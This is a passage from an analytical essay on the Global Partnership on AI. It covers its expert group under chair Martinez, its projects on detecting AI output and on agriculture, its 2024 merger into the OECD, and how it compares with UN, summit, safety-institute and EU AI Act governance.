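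Her claim about the United States is similar. The project's members say their argument was discussed at a 2023 Senate hearing, which supplied material for President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

The European duty took much longer to reach companies. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission, but systems already on the market had until 2 December. Source code and very short strings of text are exempt, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*. Providers that fail to comply now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). It is too early to say how strictly regulators will enforce the duty. Risto Uuk, who had been one of the experts in GPAI's Future of Work group, reported in August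 that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its Claude models (Uuk, 2026, *The Watermarking Era*).

The marks don't have to be visible to people. IP STARS points out that the Commission expects detection tools to inform the public, and asks how this fits the Act's requirement to inform people when they first see the content. Someone with no reason to be suspicious won't check. The GPAI proposal has the same weakness, since its free tool would help only those who chose to use it.

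Verfassungsblog (2026) published a more fundamental objection, that Article 50(2) treats detection as a technical problem with a technical fix. On this view, detection is a political problem that depends on context, and regulators, companies and others have to keep working on it together. In Kyoto, Martinez had described the project in the technical terms this objection rejects, calling it "real tech addressing a technological problem" and saying it was neither a policy nor a framework. But the experts had written a proposal for legislation, and the companies would have to build the detectors. Their proposal was good policy advice, and more modest than the ready-made solution she described.

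### Tools for farmers and small firms

Martinez created and led the farming project, which aimed to help small and medium-sized agricultural businesses adopt AI. She hoped the technology would save water, protect arable land and help feed ten billion people. She recruited the director-general of NARO, Japan's agricultural research organisation, who she said joined the project's meetings every two weeks. GPAI listed the project under both climate change and social resilience and continued it into 2024. Its 2023 report gives no results, such as the number of farms reached or the amount of water saved, so there is little basis for judging whether the project worked.

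By October 2023, Martinez said, a trial version of the portal for small firms was running in Singapore, France, Germany and Poland. A business could use it to find out which kinds of AI might help with a particular problem and which local companies could supply them. The working group included the heads of AI Singapore and Germany's appliedAI Initiative and an adviser to Hub France IA. These organisations already promoted AI to businesses, so their links to the group probably helped to get the trials started.

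This was much closer than the detection proposal to the "actionable solutions that go beyond policy" that Martinez said governments had asked for. It was also easier to measure, because its operators could count the firms that used it and ask whether they later bought anything. GPAI published no such figures in its 2023 report.

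## Her case for GPAI and what happened after the OECD merger

Martinez made her fullest public case for GPAI at the Kyoto forum in October 2023, during her first year as chair. In Digital Watch's transcript, she says governments had given the experts an unusual mandate. They could advise on policy, but they also had to "bring solutions that we can implement" and look for standards every member could accept.

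The reasoning behind this is good. A government that wants to regulate AI, or use it well, needs help from people who have built it, and most of them work in universities and companies. In an ordinary consultation, officials ask for their opinion once, usually on a text already drafted. GPAI's experts could work on a problem for a year or two and produce something for a government to try. One of Martinez's examples was a project on intellectual property in AI that began in 2022. The experts held workshops on writing contracts for this intellectual property with the Max Planck Institute in Germany and Duke University in the United States, and planned an incubator for 2024.

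She also praised what she called "federated" governance. France and Canada lent the experts research institutes, so GPAI did not need a large headquarters and the experts could stay in their jobs at home. Project teams could invite specialists from anywhere. When a Slovak official, whose country was not yet a member, asked about GPAI's work on regulation, she told him Slovak scientists were welcome to contribute.

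Her third point was that experts and governments met as equals. At the Montreal workshop, she said, "for the first time governments and experts were working together" for two days in one room. They asked whether a European country faced the same risks as one in the Americas, and whether both would rank those risks the same way. Such questions are useful because they can reveal disagreements before anyone writes a report. She concluded that GPAI "truly is unique because there's nothing like it".

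Alan Paic of the Secretariat added that a few large companies do much of the world's AI research and development, while governments spend their smaller budgets separately and understand the newest advances poorly. He said GPAI could pool governments' data and computing power for public research. Abhishek Singh, an Indian official, said Paic often spoke of "a CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund jointly.

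Martinez overstated GPAI's uniqueness. The OECD already ran ONE AI, a network of experts from government, business, universities and civil society. GPAI differed mainly in having its own institutes and running practical projects. The equality was also limited, and she acknowledged in the same session that the experts "serve at the pleasure of the members".

### Ownership, money and mission

The most detailed criticism is in *A new institution for governing AI?*, a commentary published by the American think tank Brookings in 2024, two months after the merger. It is much less favourable to the institutes Martinez praised. Canada and France had wanted an independent body under their own leadership, and their centres in Montreal and Paris organised all the substantive work. Other governments had no clear way to contribute and came to see GPAI as belonging to its two founders.

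In Kyoto, Martinez and her colleagues had plans that would make GPAI somewhat more decentralised. Japan was proposing a third centre, in Tokyo, and national AI institutes elsewhere were to join the projects. Even with Tokyo, though, three centres among 29 members is not very decentralised.

The centres also made GPAI harder to fund, because governments find it nearly impossible to give money to another government's institute. To attract members, GPAI had led them to expect small, voluntary or in-kind contributions. Brookings blames the resulting uncertainty for frequent staff turnover. It estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

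GPAI's common budget was far below that. By 2024 a member's contribution to the Secretariat was €54,000, according to GPAI's concept note for the merger (GPAI, 2024). If all 29 members paid, the total was about €1.6 million. The countries with centres funded those separately, so GPAI's total resources were larger, but never enough for a CERN for AI.

Brookings considers GPAI's unclear mission its most fundamental problem. Many experts joined expecting to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European governments insisted from the start that officials would make policy elsewhere, at places like the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should supply practical tools. The experts became frustrated and produced few useful results. Some of the confusion dated from GPAI's founding. The first Trump administration stayed out, then joined in 2020, partly to shape the new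 body and build a coalition that would isolate China. It also wanted a name that did not recall the UN's climate panel.

In Kyoto, Martinez seemed to accept the governments' version of the mission, since she stressed solutions over policy papers. But the project she was proudest of, on detecting AI output, was a proposal for legislation, the kind of work those governments had wanted to keep for themselves. I think this mismatch is better evidence that the mission was unclear than anything in the commentary.

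The complaint about useful results is harder to assess. Brookings did not count GPAI's projects or check which governments used them, and no academic study seems to have done so. Paic replied in Kyoto that some countries had already put the detection proposal into law, but the evidence does not support a claim that strong. Singh said India gained "a lot of insight" from the experts and the centres, but he named no policy that changed as a result.

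Brookings also clearly prefers the OECD. It credits the OECD's experts with a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a way to track incidents, and it expects the merger to solve all three of GPAI's problems. Even so, it calls GPAI the right idea at the right time, and says GPAI's most demonstrable success is that its membership nearly doubled.

### How the merger happened

When Martinez spoke in Kyoto, the agreement that kept GPAI's Secretariat at the OECD was due to expire in less than three months. According to GPAI, members tried and failed to negotiate a replacement during 2023. They extended it to 30 June 2024, and a working group that began with 18 governments met five times to find a permanent arrangement.

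Some officials had hoped GPAI would be more independent. India's Kavita Bhatia said in Kyoto that her government wanted GPAI to become for AI what the World Health Organization is for health. That December in New Delhi, GPAI's ministers promised to strengthen its "unique and independent identity". By March 2024 GPAI had two options left. It could keep its structure and find a Secretariat outside the OECD, or join the OECD's AI work and keep its name. The governments chose to join the OECD's work.

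The final text went to ministers on 26 June with a deadline of 28 June, and silence counted as approval. In its account of these talks, GPAI mentions only governments and the Secretariat, not the experts whose group the plan dissolved.

The OECD announced the merger at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024 (OECD, 2024). The integrated partnership started with 44 countries: the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

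Its main working body is the Plenary, where governments meet at least twice a year. They decide by consensus on the work programme, the budget, new members and publications. The Council is the same membership at ministerial level and sets the general direction. A smaller Steering Group prepares proposals between Plenary meetings. The experts' position changed as follows:

| | Before July 2024 | Under the merger plan |
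|---|---|---|
| Expert body | MEG, with about 150 experts and its own chair | One community formed from the MEG and ONE AI, with no overall chair specified |
| Steering body | Experts and other non-government members hold 6 of 12 seats, with votes | Stakeholder groups, centres and working-group co-chairs take part, but the body makes no decisions |
| Approval of the work plan | Executive Council of governments | Plenary of governments, with experts as observers who cannot vote |
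| Writing of reports | Experts in working groups | OECD Secretariat, in consultation with experts |

### Did it answer the criticisms?

The merger solved most of the funding problem. The OECD's core budget now pays for most of the Secretariat's work, and members outside the OECD pay €20,000 a year. Governments also have a stronger claim to ownership, because each has the same say in the Plenary whether or not it hosts a centre. The mission is clearer too, because the Secretariat produces policy analysis with the experts' help while the centres concentrate on practical projects.

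However, the experts lost formal power. "Equal footing" in the merger documents means equality between countries, whereas Martinez cared about equality between governments and experts. On the old Steering Committee, the non-government half could block a disputed proposal by voting together, but the new Steering Group does not make decisions.

A report like the detection proposal now needs the Plenary's consensus to carry the GPAI name, so a single government could stop it. The centres and experts can still run projects under a separate "associated" label, after giving members three weeks to comment, but they have to find the money elsewhere.

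Seeking consensus among more governments has already led to a small omission. In the July declaration, GPAI (2024) reaffirmed its commitment to UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. At the enlarged Council's first meeting, in Belgrade in December 2024, someone suggested mentioning that recommendation, but the chair declined because members did not fully agree. The Belgrade declaration (GPAI, 2024) does not mention it.

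At the same meeting, the heads of the three centres reported on the expert community's work, according to GPAI's record (2025). This was an early sign that they now speak for the experts. The attendance list includes representatives of business, trade unions and the technical community, but none of civil society and no chair of the experts. Several delegations asked for a stronger commitment to the multistakeholder approach, which the July declaration had promised to keep and strengthen.

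The position of the working groups' co-chairs has also become less certain. The concept note gave them seats on the Steering Group, but the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* does not mention them in its description of the group. That page is only a summary, so the OECD may have left them out for brevity.

There is a reasonable case for the merger. The Tokyo centre's organisers, writing in the OECD's *Advancing human-centric AI* (2025), call it "a big step forward" because it combines the OECD's influence on policy with GPAI's practical experiments. Brookings points out that the OECD has had a formal system for involving outside groups since 2008, which gives them access to most documents and direct discussions with governments. An expert might sensibly prefer being heard at the OECD to voting in a body that governments were neglecting. The merger therefore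 answered much of the criticism but weakened the equality that Martinez prized.

### GPAI's work in 2025 and 2026

The innovation workshops that Martinez fought for have survived. More than 170 people attended the one in Tokyo in May 2025, including officials from many Southeast Asian countries. They worked on AI in poorer countries, open-source AI, AI in many languages, and how to make countries' rules compatible. Lee Tiedrich, the Duke University professor who had led the intellectual property project, was among the speakers and moderators.

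The fourth workshop took place in Brazil on 19 and 20 May 2026. Seventy-five government representatives and experts from more than fifteen countries attended, according to CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). That is about the size of the Montreal workshop in 2023. The results feed into the centres' work plan, so experts still have a direct way to start projects.

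The centres are supporting nine associated projects in 2026, according to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*. One gives teams mentors to help them put responsible AI into practice, and another helps public institutions share data while protecting privacy. A third connects laboratories that study how AI changes work. Two new projects came out of the Tokyo workshop. One aims to build datasets and models for more languages and cultures, and the other aims to create an open platform where people can test and share good practice.

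Governments have given the main programme different priorities. At the Council meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, members listed better tracking of national AI policies, live data on computing capacity and investment, and analysis of AI agents (GPAI, 2026). They also want to improve the Hiroshima Process reporting system, through which developers voluntarily describe how they follow the Process's code of conduct. An AI policy toolkit is meant for non-member countries as well as members. The list still includes agriculture, the subject of Martinez's own project.

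Most of this work involves collecting comparable information and helping officials use it, which the OECD was already good at. It is useful, but quite different from the solutions "beyond policy" that Martinez promised in Kyoto, which now come mainly from the centres.

The Council also welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia, which brought the membership to 46 countries and the EU. Applicants must show that they promote responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and the Belgrade declaration reaffirmed the values of democracy. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, so its admission is hard to reconcile with either. Martinez had told the Kyoto audience that democracy was one of the world's pillars and a theme of several GPAI projects. A wider membership may make GPAI's advice more influential, but it also makes members less likely to agree on subjects such as surveillance.

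### Martinez since the merger

The merger removed both of Martinez's posts, chair of the MEG and co-chair of the Steering Committee. Speakers' agencies have been slow to update their profiles of her. Premium Speakers' *Keynote Speaker, Interview Guest & Moderator*, still online in 2026, says she "currently serves" in both. Thinking Heads describes her only as an appointed member of GPAI's expert group.

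Her profile for the PostTrade 360° conference in September 2025 lists GPAI as her organisation and says she leads a project there called "Safe and Trustworthy AI for Standardised Data Governance". It refers to her election as chair as a past event. She also sits on the board of SciTheWorld, a company that makes software for financial services and government credit agencies.

A data project would fit her advice to companies, but no project with that title is among the seven that the OECD describes from the centres' 2026 plan. Two of the seven concern data sharing. Her project may be one of the two that the OECD doesn't describe, or part of a working group, or it may have ended. She probably wrote the profile herself, and no known GPAI document confirms the role.

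Her view of the merger is also unclear, and the profile does not mention it. In Kyoto she wanted a centre in Tokyo, more experts from developing countries and closer work with governments, and the integrated partnership offers all three. She also said GPAI's strength lay in "multi-stakeholder equity", which is less evident in the new rules.

### GPAI among today's AI initiatives

Her claim that nothing else resembled GPAI is much weaker in 2026, because governments have created several other places to discuss AI. The broadest is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It is open to every UN member state, and companies, researchers and civil society can take part, but it can't make binding decisions. *The Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN University's policy research centre, describes plans to help countries build their capacity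 and to set up a hub for AI partnerships.

The UN also has a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and assess the evidence without prescribing policy. This panel is more like the climate panel that inspired GPAI than GPAI was.

Spain, which had nominated Martinez to GPAI, has put considerable effort into both. It and Costa Rica jointly promoted the Dialogue (Europa Press, *Óscar López participa en el primer Diálogo Global de la ONU*, 2026). In 2025 it gave €3 million to support the UN initiatives (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026), more than fifty times what a GPAI member had been contributing to the Secretariat. How much the UN does with its new role may depend on who succeeds António Guterres as Secretary-General, a choice that Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues call critical in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future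 of AI* (2026).

The AI summits attract more attention than GPAI but have less organisation behind them. Governments, companies and civil society attend, but governments sign the declarations. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed voluntary initiatives but made no concrete commitment to regulate AI, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026).

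No permanent body checks whether the promises made at AI summits are kept. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* adds that the choice of hosts is unclear, so civil society groups can't plan ahead and end up reacting to each summit. GPAI does better on this point because it has a permanent Secretariat, regular meetings and a published work programme.

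The network of AI safety institutes is narrower and more technical. Ten governments, counting the EU, founded it in November 2024 so that their specialists could compare methods for testing advanced models. The Canadian institute says it works with experts from government, business and universities, and that its concerns include systems that may "hinder human oversight" (Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*). The network cannot order a company to change or withdraw a model, but its members have staff who examine models full time, which GPAI's experts lacked.

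Only the EU can compel companies to act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale in Europe and impose fines. (Officials in Brussels also abbreviate "general-purpose AI" to GPAI.) Companies, academics and civil society advise through a forum, and member states sit on a separate board. The AI Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the Commission when they suspect that a model poses a serious risk. The Commission decides how to respond to an alert, and it can use its legal powers to investigate. No GPAI member government ever gave Martinez's experts a way to trigger an investigation of this kind.
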